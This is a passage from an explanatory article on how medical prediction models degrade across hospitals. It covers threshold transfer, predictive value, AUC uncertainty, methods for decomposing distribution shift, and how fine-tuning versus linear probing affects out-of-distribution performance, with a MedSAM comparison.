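| Expected calibration error | 0.049 | 0.160 |

Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency across groups of predictions, more than tripled. The AUC fell by 0.115, or 24% of the discrimination above chance, but sensitivity fell by 53 percentage points. On average over three training runs, the model missed 267 of the 457 images that warranted referral. Sheng and colleagues describe this as a "high-specificity operating profile", which is accurate but understates how much missed referrals matter for a disease that people screen for.

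They also tried a far lower threshold, about 0.014, chosen to catch at least 99% of referable cases among the APTOS validation images. On Messidor-2 it caught 68% of referable cases, because the scores had shifted too much for a safety margin set at the first site to be enough.

Scores can shift in either direction. Rafferty and Rajan's chest X-ray network flagged too many people in Boston, while this one flagged too few. *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms* tested regression models for epilepsy at several African sites and found no single adjustment that worked everywhere. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the median relative loss of accuracy from 0.38 to 0.05 in Kilifi, Kenya, but increased it from 0.06 to 0.19 in Iganga, Uganda.

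Correcting a model's probabilities also makes its old thresholds obsolete. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* recalibrated a model that sorts sick children by urgency. The predicted risks moved towards zero, so keeping about the same number of children in each category required lowering one threshold from 0.08 to 0.026 and the other from 0.4 to 0.13. A hospital that had corrected the probabilities but kept the old thresholds would have classified many urgent cases as less urgent.

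A result with the carried-over threshold therefore applies to a hospital that installs the software as it is. A hospital that can adjust the threshold before using the software needs the result with a locally chosen threshold. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* recommends freezing the network, choosing the threshold on one group of local patients, and testing once on a separate group.

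### When a flag means less

The pneumonia classifier's flags were right less often at hospital B because the disease was rarer there. The share of flagged patients who have the disease is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, it is 50% at a prevalence of 20% and 17% at a prevalence of 5%.

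In the diabetes example, prevalence fell from 18.5% in the first survey to 13.3% in the second, while the model's sensitivity fell from 76.2% to 68.7% and its specificity from 69.5% to 67.2%. These figures imply that positive predictive value fell from about 36% to 24%. The lower prevalence alone would have reduced it to about 28%, so most of the fall would have occurred even if sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

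Net benefit also takes into account how bad a false alarm is. If doctors would act on a risk of 10%, they accept up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts as one-ninth of a correct flag. In general, for a threshold t:

net benefit = (correct flags − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 of the 894 women and wrongly flagged 164, for a net benefit of 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The model's advantage was equivalent to only about 1.4 more correctly treated cancers per 100 women, despite its AUC of 0.91, because nearly half of the women had cancer and treating everyone was already a reasonable policy. Net benefit is the measure for deciding whether to use a model at all. Pall and colleagues report that the diabetes model had a positive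 net benefit on the telephone survey at thresholds from 10% to about 18%. Above that, its net benefit was negative, so using it would be worse than screening nobody.

### How many patients a drop needs

An external AUC from a small test could easily have come out higher or lower with different patients. A formula by Hanley and McNeil, which *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* uses for planning, estimates by how much. For an AUC of A, with n₁ patients who have the disease and n₀ who do not:

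variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the chance that two random ill patients both rank above a random healthy one, and Q₂ estimates the chance that one random ill patient ranks above two random healthy ones. The formula includes them because each patient appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

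With an AUC of 0.80 and 50 patients in each group, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The variance is 0.00198 and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0445. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUC, from about 0.71 to 0.89. If the internal AUC was 0.85, chance could easily have produced the drop of 0.05.

The internal score also has error. If it too came from 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, adding the two variances gives a 95% interval for the drop of about −0.07 to 0.17. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 0.85 to 0.80, researchers would need about 540 ill and 540 healthy patients in each of the two tests. Precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. The angiopoietin-2 calculation assumed 193 patients, but only 41 of them had the condition of interest, and with an expected AUC of 0.75 the standard error was 0.047.

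Comparing two models on the same patients takes fewer people than comparing one model at two hospitals, because an unusually difficult group of patients lowers both models' scores. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated the sample sizes needed for a baseline AUC of 0.80. Detecting a difference of 0.10 required 36 to 142 patients per group, and detecting a difference of 0.02 required 909 to 3,709. The number within each range depends mainly on how closely the two models' scores agree and whether the scores are continuous. Researchers can therefore often establish a gap between an outside model and a local one with too few patients to establish a drop between hospitals.

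As in Camelyon17, counting images can overstate the amount of evidence. The second bowel-tissue collection has 7,180 images but only 25 slides, and images from one slide tend to resemble one another. Sinhal and colleagues allow for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of images per slide and ρ is the correlation between their results. With about 287 images per slide and an assumed correlation of 0.1, which is not extreme, the design effect is nearly 30, so the 7,180 images carry about as much information as 240 independent ones. Applying the same correction to the first collection gives MedGemma's 5.4-point drop a margin of error of about 7 points, so the drop could be zero.

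The figure after a ± sign may measure variation between training runs rather than between patients. *ORDER-DR* reports an external AUC of 0.861 ± 0.016, where 0.016 is the standard deviation over three training runs, each with a different random split of APTOS. It doesn't show how much the AUC would change with other patients.

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, propose dividing the total variance of an external score into two parts and reporting both. One part is due to the limited validation sample. The other is due to the limited development sample, because a different sample could have produced a somewhat different model. In their case study, the development part ranged from 12% of the variance for the Brier score to 78% for the calibration slope, so a larger external test would have done little to reduce the uncertainty in the slope.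 A hospital about to install one fixed set of weights may care mostly about the validation part, but a researcher who claims that a fine-tuning method transfers well needs both.

### The range to expect at the next hospital

The diabetes test had more than a million respondents, so its sampling error was tiny, but the AUC could still differ from 0.717 in the next population. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) makes the same point about intervals calculated from individual patients, which ignore differences between hospitals and so understate the uncertainty about a new hospital.

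A prediction interval includes those differences. Researchers first average the results from several hospitals and estimate τ², the variance of the true performance between hospitals once sampling error is removed. The interval is then:

average ± t × √(τ² + standard error of the average²)

Here t is a multiplier slightly above 2 unless there are very few hospitals. A confidence interval for the average leaves out τ², so its width shrinks towards zero as researchers add hospitals. The prediction interval never becomes that narrow, because adding hospitals doesn't reduce the differences between them.

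*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* combined 34 reports and found an average AUC of 0.913 (95% confidence interval 0.887 to 0.933, prediction interval 0.660 to 0.983). *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* found an average AUC of 0.791 for models that predict death after a heart-valve replacement. Its prediction interval was 0.480 to 0.940, which includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. Both reviews pool different models, so their prediction intervals show the range to expect from some model in a new setting and are probably too wide for one particular model at its next hospital.

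The seven pancreas centres in Cyst-X come closer to that case, since all the networks had the same design and training method. A rough calculation from the AUCs and intervals reported for T1-weighted scans gives an average AUC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.72) and a prediction interval of about 0.56 to 0.76. The internal AUC was 0.71, so the drop at an eighth centre could plausibly be anything from −0.05 (a gain) to 0.15. Sampling error could explain most of the spread between the seven centres, but seven centres are too few to estimate τ² well.

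Prediction intervals work for calibration too. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) introduces methods for drawing an average calibration curve with a prediction band for a hypothetical new centre. The range is sometimes narrow. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), one model's results from eight UK regions gave an expected calibration slope of 0.995 in London, with a 95% range of 0.949 to 1.042. This range depends on the assumption that London differs from the eight regions no more than they differ from one another. The slope at a hospital in another country, or at one with a different kind of scanner, could fall well outside it.

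## Separating a change in patients from a failure of the model

A model can score lower at a new hospital even if every risk it predicts there is correct. Suppose a model predicts each patient's risk of death within a year exactly. At hospital A, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, and the model's AUC is 0.74. At hospital B, 10% of the patients have a 10% risk and 90% have a 50% risk. The AUC there is only 0.57, because in most pairs of patients both have the same risk, so the model can't rank one above the other.

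*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that the effect of a new case mix depends on the direction of causation. In prognosis, traits such as age and severity cause the later outcome. If only the mix of those traits changes, the predicted risks stay correct but the AUC changes, as in the example. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, and the paper defines a change in case mix as a change in how many patients have the disease. The AUC then stays the same but calibration gets worse, as in the tests by Godau and colleagues. Milder cases can still lower the AUC, but this definition of case mix doesn't include changes in severity.

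The reason for a low score at B determines what to do next, but it does not make the score acceptable. *Targeted validation* argues that researchers should test a model in the population and setting where people will use it, and a hospital with many hard cases may get little benefit from the model even if those cases explain the low score.

### Three parts of a rise in error

Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition"), divides a rise in error between a change in patients and a failure of the model. "Error" can be any measure averaged over patients, such as the share of wrong answers or the Brier score. The source is the data used to develop the model, and the target is the new data.

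The obvious approach is to compare the model's error on the same kind of patient in both places, but this works only for kinds of patient that occur in both. DISDE therefore uses an imaginary group, the shared distribution, made up mostly of patients who are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of patients of kind x in the source and the target, their frequency in the shared distribution is proportional to

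p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

1. The change in error from the source's patients to the shared ones, with outcomes as they are in the source. This is large if the target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source.
2. The change in error on the shared patients when their outcomes follow the target's pattern instead of the source's. This measures the changed relation between inputs and outcome.
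3. The change in error from the shared patients to the target's, with outcomes as they are in the target. This is large if the model does badly on patients who were rare or absent in the source.

An invented example has only two kinds of patient:

| | Share of source | Error in source | Share of target | Error in target | Share of shared distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.10 | 58.4% |
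| Hard cases | 20% | 0.30 | 70% | 0.40 | 41.6% |
| All | 100% | 0.14 | 100% | 0.31 | 100% |

The last column comes from the formula, which gives 0.24 / 1.1 = 0.218 for easy cases and 0.14 / 0.9 = 0.156 for hard ones. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.584 and 0.416. The error on the shared patients is 0.584 × 0.10 + 0.416 × 0.30 = 0.183 with the source's error rates and 0.584 × 0.10 + 0.416 × 0.40 = 0.225 with the target's.

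| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source to shared patients | 0.183 − 0.140 | 0.043 |
| Changed relation | 0.225 − 0.183 | 0.042 |
| Shared to target patients | 0.310 − 0.225 | 0.085 |

The first and third terms both come from the case mix and add up to about 0.128, or three-quarters of the 0.17 rise. The other 0.042 comes from the changed relation. Cai and colleagues advise against reading much into the split between the two case-mix terms because it is somewhat arbitrary.

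The division between case mix and changed relation also depends partly on the choice of reference group. Only the hard cases became harder, so the changed relation would account for more of the rise in a group with more hard cases, 0.07 if calculated on the target's patients and 0.02 if calculated on the source's. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to which of several shared distributions they used, but two papers that use different reference groups can report quite different shares for the same model and data.

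Real patients differ in too many ways for researchers to sort them into kinds and count each kind, so they train a second classifier to tell source patients from target patients. With equal numbers of both, they weight each source patient by the predicted probability of belonging to the target, and each target patient by the predicted probability of belonging to the source. In the example, an easy case has a 27% chance of belonging to the target and a hard case has a 78% chance. These weights change the source's 80:20 mix of easy and hard cases to the shared 58:42 mix.

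### Hard patients, or too few of them in training

A large case-mix share does not rule out a failure of the model, because patients can be hard to predict for two reasons. The available information may not be enough to predict their outcomes, or the model may have been trained on too few patients like them. More training data can help only with the second problem.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with US census data. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, from scratch to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right for 66% of the general population. Using DISDE, they attributed the loss mainly to the third term, and a new model trained on more people of all ages reached 73%. In a milder version, where young people were overrepresented in the training data, the first term was larger, and reweighting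 the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Both losses came from a difference in case mix, and better training reduced both.

A changed relation can also have a simple remedy. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia, without information on education, was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland are better educated on average, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the loss to this changed relation. Retraining on the West Virginia data with education included raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from that state.

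Education became part of the case mix once the researchers recorded it. How a difference is classified therefore depends on what the analysis includes. This is awkward for images, which have no natural list of traits. Researchers can use a network's internal features in place of the inputs, as Cai and colleagues did with satellite photographs. They compared ordinary training with a method that trains a network to produce similar features for the source and target data. The method reduced the performance loss from the mix of features but increased the loss from the changed relation between features and labels, and the network did no better on the target.

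### Membership models

Medical statisticians have a simpler method for the same question. *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation* summarizes a three-step procedure by Debray and colleagues, in which researchers measure how similar the development and external patients are, measure the model's performance, and then use the similarity to interpret that performance.

For the first step, they can use a membership model, usually a logistic regression that predicts which of the two datasets a patient belongs to. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* uses one that includes all of the original model's predictors and the outcome. An AUC near 0.5 means the two groups are hard to tell apart. In the example with easy and hard cases, a membership model whose only input was whether each patient was an easy or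 a hard case would have an AUC of 0.75.

If the groups are nearly indistinguishable, the external test mostly measures what *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* calls reproducibility, and a clear fall in performance is worrying. If the groups differ and the model still does well, this is evidence of transportability, the ability to work in a related but different population. If the groups differ and performance falls, the result is hard to interpret, because either the new case mix or a faulty model could be responsible.

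Reweighting the target's cases to match the source shows how much of the gap comes from the change in patients. In a 2020 abstract for the *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* symposium, de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose standardizing the AUC to separate differences in case mix from wrong coefficients. The same idea works for error rates. In the example, researchers would weight each easy case in the target by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, and each hard case by 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. The target's error then falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The internal error was 0.14, so most of the gap disappears once the patients match.

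### Similar and dissimilar patients at five heart hospitals

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that a membership model learns whatever best separates two datasets, which may have little to do with how unusual a patient is. A logistic regression can only separate the datasets with a straight boundary, so it may rate a patient who is very different from everyone in the development data as very typical of that data. Training a membership model also requires both datasets, and researchers have to train a new one for each external hospital.

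They instead use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Because it is trained only on development patients, it reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error measures how much a patient differs from the development patients. The developers can send the trained autoencoder to another hospital without sending any patient records.

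The question researchers ask can then depend on where doctors will use the model. If doctors will use it at the original hospitals, the external patients serve as a test, and the main question is whether performance holds up after reweighting them to resemble the development patients. If doctors will use it at the new hospital, the model will have to handle unusual patients too. The researchers therefore split the new hospital's patients into two groups by how dissimilar they are to the development patients, and score each group without reweighting. The cutoff is the dissimilarity that 90% of development patients fall below.

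They tried this on a Dutch registry of patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter, using the 10,693 patients from the five hospitals with the most patients. They trained a logistic regression from scratch on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, then tested it on the fifth. They measured performance with the Brier score.

| Hospital left out | Patients | Died within 30 days | Gap between internal and external score | Gap after matching | Dissimilar group |
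|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,672 | 2.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 2 | 2,203 | 3.2% | No | – | Small |
| 3 | 2,141 | 3.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Small |
| 4 | 2,005 | 3.9% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 5 | 1,672 | 2.7% | Yes | Remained | Substantial |

At Hospital 4, an ordinary external validation would have suggested that the model transfers badly. But matching removed most of the apparent loss of performance, and the error rose gradually as patients became more dissimilar, then jumped in the most unusual tenth. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the original hospitals could keep using the model if software flagged very unusual patients and withheld predictions for them. Hospital 4 would ideally use an adapted model, because many of its patients are in the dissimilar group.

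The dissimilar group had a higher (worse) Brier score at all five hospitals, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model predicted worse for them, because the score rises with the death rate even when the predicted risks are correct. If 3% of a group die and the model gives everyone a 3% risk, the Brier score is 0.029. If both figures are 8%, the score is 0.074. If the dissimilar patients were also more likely to die, some of the difference would have appeared even with correct predicted risks. AUC also differed between the groups, but it too depends on the mix of patients.

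Only 56% of Hospital 5's patients had the valve inserted through the artery in the groin, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere, but weighting the patients to match on traits like this one did not remove the loss of performance. The researchers point out that the hospital's death rate after weighting was 2.8%, compared with 3.4% in the development data, so the relation between the predictors and death may differ there. This explanation seems incomplete, because fewer deaths would normally lower the Brier score. The model probably also misjudged which patients would die. But Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths, so chance may have contributed.

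### Tracing the loss to particular variables

A hospital that knows case mix caused a loss still does not know which difference between the patients mattered. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) first divides the loss into parts due to changes in demographics, in the other inputs given the demographics, and in the outcome given all inputs. It then divides each of the last two parts among individual variables.

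Their main medical example uses patients from one hospital. They trained gradient-boosted trees from scratch on 20 variables, 16 of them diagnosis codes, to predict whether a patient would return to the hospital within 30 days. When they moved the model from general patients to patients with heart failure, accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because of covariate shift. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages would not have helped find the cause. The decomposition identified two diagnosis codes, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

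The result suggests that the model was already doing badly on general patients with similar records, and that the heart failure group included many more of them. Even so, an accuracy of 53% is close to chance and not acceptable. The natural next step would be to retrain with more weight on such patients and, if that failed, to look for better predictors.

A drop of similar size can have the opposite cause. The same researchers trained a neural network to predict who has public health insurance in Nebraska, then applied it in Louisiana. Accuracy fell from 84% to 66%, mainly because the inputs, especially income, were related to insurance differently there. They suggest the cost of living may explain this, since the same income buys more in one state than in the other.

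Researchers often divide a loss among many causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total among the players who produced it. A cause's contribution depends on what has already changed, so the Shapley value averages that contribution over all possible orders. In the earlier example, if the case mix changes first, it adds 0.10 to the error and the changed relation then adds 0.07. If the relation changes first, it adds 0.02 and the case mix then adds 0.15. The Shapley values are therefore 0.125 for case mix and 0.045 for the changed relation.

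Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values and a diagram of which variables cause which others to attribute a change in performance to its causes. They tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained from scratch on hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied in the South. They had deliberately removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew one cause in advance. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in Brier score to age, and adding older patients back reduced the rise by 36.6%. The method assumes that the diagram is right and that the data include every variable in it. These are strong assumptions, because different causal explanations can produce the same rise in error, and the data alone are generally not enough to tell which is true.

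They also applied the method to Camelyon17, a lymph-node dataset from five hospitals. This example is the closest of these to a fine-tuned foundation model, because it used linear probing on a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet. Most of the loss between hospitals came from covariate shift, but the hospitals' slides look so different that there may be few comparable images on which to detect a change in the relation between image and label.

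### When the recorded data change and the patients do not

Covariate shift can also come from the way a hospital records its data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied another readmission model, also made of gradient-boosted trees, that was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats poor and uninsured people. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up about 42% of the new hospital's patients. The paper's method tests whether any sizeable subgroup has lost an unacceptable amount of accuracy, then looks for a few variables that could explain the loss.

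The number of earlier emergency visits was the top explanation for both the covariate shift and the changed relation, so the researchers suspected that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals. They checked and found that the hospitals' software extracted it differently. Retraining the model on the new patients would have been an indirect way to fix this data error. After the researchers corrected it, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift in any subgroup.

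*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a more general version of the problem. If staff change which tests they order or how often they record a pulse, both the observed mix of inputs and their relation to the outcome can change even though the patients are the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a statistical description of a shift can fit more than one cause.

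### A blood-pressure model with identical inputs

*When Validation Fails* (Azam and Singh, 2025) tried to rule out differences in the data's format. The study trained a combination of tree models from scratch on the intensive-care database MIMIC-III to predict a patient's average systolic blood pressure, then tested it on 1,060 patients from eICU, which covers many US hospitals. One version of the model used only 16 inputs that both databases define the same way and record for nearly everyone, such as age, heart rate and sodium level.

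Azam and Singh measured performance with R², the share of the variation between patients that the model explains. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and a negative value means it does worse. The 16-input model had an R² of 0.214 in MIMIC-III and −0.115 in eICU. Reweighting the training patients to resemble those in eICU left R² at −0.141, and rescaling the predictions raised it only to 0.024. Azam and Singh conclude that neither missing inputs nor simple covariate shift explains the failure, and that the relationship between the inputs and blood pressure differs between institutions.

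The model clearly failed in eICU, but the cause is less certain. The paper's explanation is that the rescaling was fitted on MIMIC-III patients, so it could not correct an error specific to eICU. The paper also reports that the 16-input model had a lower R² in eICU than a 22-input version, whose R² was −0.024. But the 16-input model's typical error was smaller, at 17.3 mmHg compared with 18.7. Both can be true only if blood pressure varied less among the patients in the 16-input test, so the two R² values don't come from the same test.

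Defining the inputs identically also does not account for differences in how hospitals treat patients. The 16 inputs do not include drugs that raise or lower blood pressure, because eICU lacked usable data on them. If two hospitals use these drugs differently, patients with the same pulse and sodium level will have different blood pressures. As in the missing-education problem, this difference in treatment would look like a changed relation, however carefully the researchers matched the other inputs.

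### Overlap, unmeasured variables and labels

All of these comparisons need types of patients that occur in both the source and the target. Suppose only 2% of the target's patients were easy cases instead of 30%. In a sample of 1,000, matching the source's mix would mean giving 20 patients 80% of the total weight, and the result would be about as precise as one from 30 unweighted patients. DISDE avoids such extreme weights by concentrating on the types of patients found in both. For types that never occurred in the source, nobody can tell whether the relation changed or the model never learned about them, and DISDE includes their errors in the third term either way.

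The problem is worse for images. A classifier may tell two hospitals' scans apart almost perfectly by their appearance, which leaves hardly any shared cases. Researchers can match patients on recorded traits instead, but the records may lack detail. Wu, Wu and Zou (2021), in *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*, trained networks to detect collapsed lungs at three US institutions and tested each one at the other two. They matched the patients on age, sex, other diagnoses, the angle of the X-ray and the shape of the image. The AUC of the network from the National Institutes of Health fell by 0.135 at Stanford, and these traits explained about 0.04 of that drop. Across all six tests, the traits explained 27% of the loss on average, but almost none of the loss between Stanford and Boston.

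The unexplained 73% includes differences in labelling and every difference that the datasets did not record, such as scanner settings, so it does not measure how faulty the networks were. Outcomes other than diagnoses have the same problem. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) states that patients with the same data can have different outcomes at different centres because of differences in standards of care and in unrecorded traits such as genetic alterations.

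Finally, separating the two requires outcomes for the target's patients. Membership models and autoencoders can measure similarity without outcomes, but they cannot measure error. In the example with easy and hard cases, researchers without target labels could apply the source's error rates to the target's mix of cases and predict an error of 0.24. The actual error was 0.31, and they would need labels from the target to discover the other 0.07, some of which might be disagreement between the two sites' labellers.

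## What fine-tuning does to performance outside the training data

Methods such as DISDE can trace a loss to new patients or to a changed relation between inputs and outcome, but they don't show whether the same pretrained model would have lost less if its developers had adapted it differently. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues argued that full fine-tuning can itself cause part of the loss by damaging good features the model learned in pretraining. Their argument predicts when this damage should occur, and some of those predictions can be checked against medical studies from 2025 and 2026.

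### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

The argument is easiest to follow with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the correct weights are (2, 2). The pretrained encoder combines the inputs into one feature with weights (1, 1), so it adds them. The head multiplies this feature by a number that starts at 1, so the whole model starts with weights (1, 1). These weights are in the right proportion but half the right size.

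Suppose also that x₂ is zero in every training case from hospital A, but not at hospital B. The training data then lie only on the first axis and contain no information about x₂.

Linear probing changes only the head. The head has to be 2 to fit the training cases, which gives the whole model weights of (2, 2). The model is now correct at hospital B too, because the pretrained encoder already weighted the inputs in the right proportion.

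Fine-tuning changes the head and both feature weights together. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each number according to how much it affects the error on the training cases. The second feature weight multiplies an input that is always zero, so it has no effect on the error and stays at 1. The head and the first feature weight start at the same value and have equal effects, so they grow together until their product is 2. Each ends at √2, or about 1.41. With a training case of x₁ = 1 and a learning rate (step size) of 0.1, training goes like this:

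| | Head | Feature weights | Weights of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After one step | 1.2 | (1.2, 1) | (1.44, 1.2) |
| After two steps | 1.33 | (1.33, 1) | (1.78, 1.33) |
| End | 1.41 | (1.41, 1) | (2, 1.41) |

The fine-tuned model makes no errors at hospital A, but for a patient at B with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it gives 1.41 when the correct output is 2. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Fine-tuning stretched the feature along the training data but not in the other direction, and the head now suits only the stretched direction. Stopping early would not help, because the model's weight on x₂ rises from 1 to 1.41 during fine-tuning and never gets close to 2.

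Developers can avoid the problem in this example by linear probing before fine-tuning. Probing sets the head to 2, which fits the training cases, so fine-tuning has no error to correct and leaves the weights at (2, 2).

The head's starting value affects the final model because training changes the head and the features together. With very small steps, the square of the head minus the square of the first feature weight stays constant. If the head starts at 0, another common choice, this difference stays at −1 and the model ends with weights (2, 1.25). That is worse than (2, 1.41) because the head had to change more, and the first feature weight changed more with it.

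Small changes to the example show when fine-tuning should do better. If the pretrained feature weights were (1, 2), linear probing would double them to (2, 4), while fine-tuning would end at (2, 2.83), which is closer to the correct weights of (2, 2). If instead the pretrained weights were (1, 1), hospital A's cases varied in both inputs and the correct weights were (2, 3), linear probing could only reach a compromise such as (2.5, 2.5), because it can't change the ratio between the two weights. Fine-tuning could fit (2, 3) exactly, which is why it usually performs better in-distribution.

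Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with many inputs. Fine-tuning doesn't change the features in directions that the training data do not span, so the model can be accurate in those directions only if the head gets close to its ideal value. But if the head starts far from that value, getting there requires large changes to the features in the directions that the data do span, and those changes also cause errors. A model that starts with a random head therefore has some out-of-distribution error throughout fine-tuning, even if the pretrained features are perfect. Real networks are not linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

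### Ten tests on pictures

Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested the prediction on real networks by adapting several pretrained image models in three ways and evaluating them on ten out-of-distribution datasets. The models they used are now old.

| Method | Average accuracy in-distribution | Average accuracy out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
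| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning was about 2 points better than linear probing in-distribution and 7 points worse out-of-distribution. The 7 points are an average over ten tests with very different results. The gap was 18 to 24 points in three tests and averaged only about 1 point in the other seven. In one of the three, models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. In the test most like a change of hospital, models trained on satellite photographs of North America were tested on photographs of Africa and Europe. Fine-tuning scored 32.0% and linear probing 36.6%, but the margin of error on the fine-tuning score was 3.5 points.

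As the theory predicts, fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the test data closely resembled the training data or when the pretrained features were weaker. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. In a test on new kinds of animal (brown and polar bears after training on black and sloth bears, for example), linear probing beat fine-tuning by 82% to 78%. When the researchers repeated that test with an older pretrained model, which had weaker features, fine-tuning won by 71% to 66%.

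The evidence that distortion explains these scores is less clear. In the two-input example, fine-tuning leaves the feature unchanged in the direction that the training data do not cover. In the animal test, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, presumably because pictures of different bears are mostly alike. Probing first reduced both distances to about 0.001 and gave the best scores, which is better evidence for the theory. Training for too long probably doesn't explain the scores. When the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate that worked best on the out-of-distribution data, fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

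A similar pattern appears in pathology. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Enda and colleagues classified brain tumours using UNI, a foundation model for microscope slides. Full fine-tuning and linear probing of the frozen UNI encoder did about equally well on local slides, but linear probing did better on slides from an outside collection.

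### Six ways of adapting MedSAM

Kumar and colleagues saw their results as part of growing evidence that lightweight methods, which update only a small part of a model, do better under distribution shift. But *When Adaptation Hurts* (Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues, August 2026) reports a case where changing fewer weights was not safer.

MedSAM is a foundation model that outlines whatever lies inside a box drawn by the user. An image encoder processes the picture, a prompt encoder processes the box, and a mask decoder combines their outputs into an outline. MedSAM's developers trained it on more than a million medical images. Haralovic and colleagues adapted it to outline skin lesions, training it on 80% of a collection of 2,594 close-up skin photographs. They then tested it on held-out photographs from that collection, 200 skin photographs from another collection, 647 breast ultrasound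 images and 362 mammograms.

They kept the prompt encoder frozen throughout and compared six methods. Full fine-tuning retrained the image encoder and the decoder, and decoder-only fine-tuning retrained just the decoder. Standard LoRA froze the original weights and trained small matrices added to both the image encoder and the decoder. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, which has about 590,000 weights, LoRA at the size used here would train about 12,000. Encoder-only LoRA added matrices only to the image encoder. The last two methods, shallow and deep visual prompt tuning, retrained the decoder and fed a few trainable vectors into the frozen image encoder alongside the image, either at the first layer (shallow) or at every layer (deep).

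The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the change in Dice relative to the untuned MedSAM, averaged over training runs.

| Method | Weights trained | Same skin collection | Other skin collection | Ultrasound and mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7 million | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |
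| Encoder-only LoRA | 4.1 million | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder-only fine-tuning | 4.1 million | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| Deep prompt tuning | 4.2 million | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |
| Shallow prompt tuning | 4.1 million | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.172 |
| Standard LoRA | 4.4 million | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |

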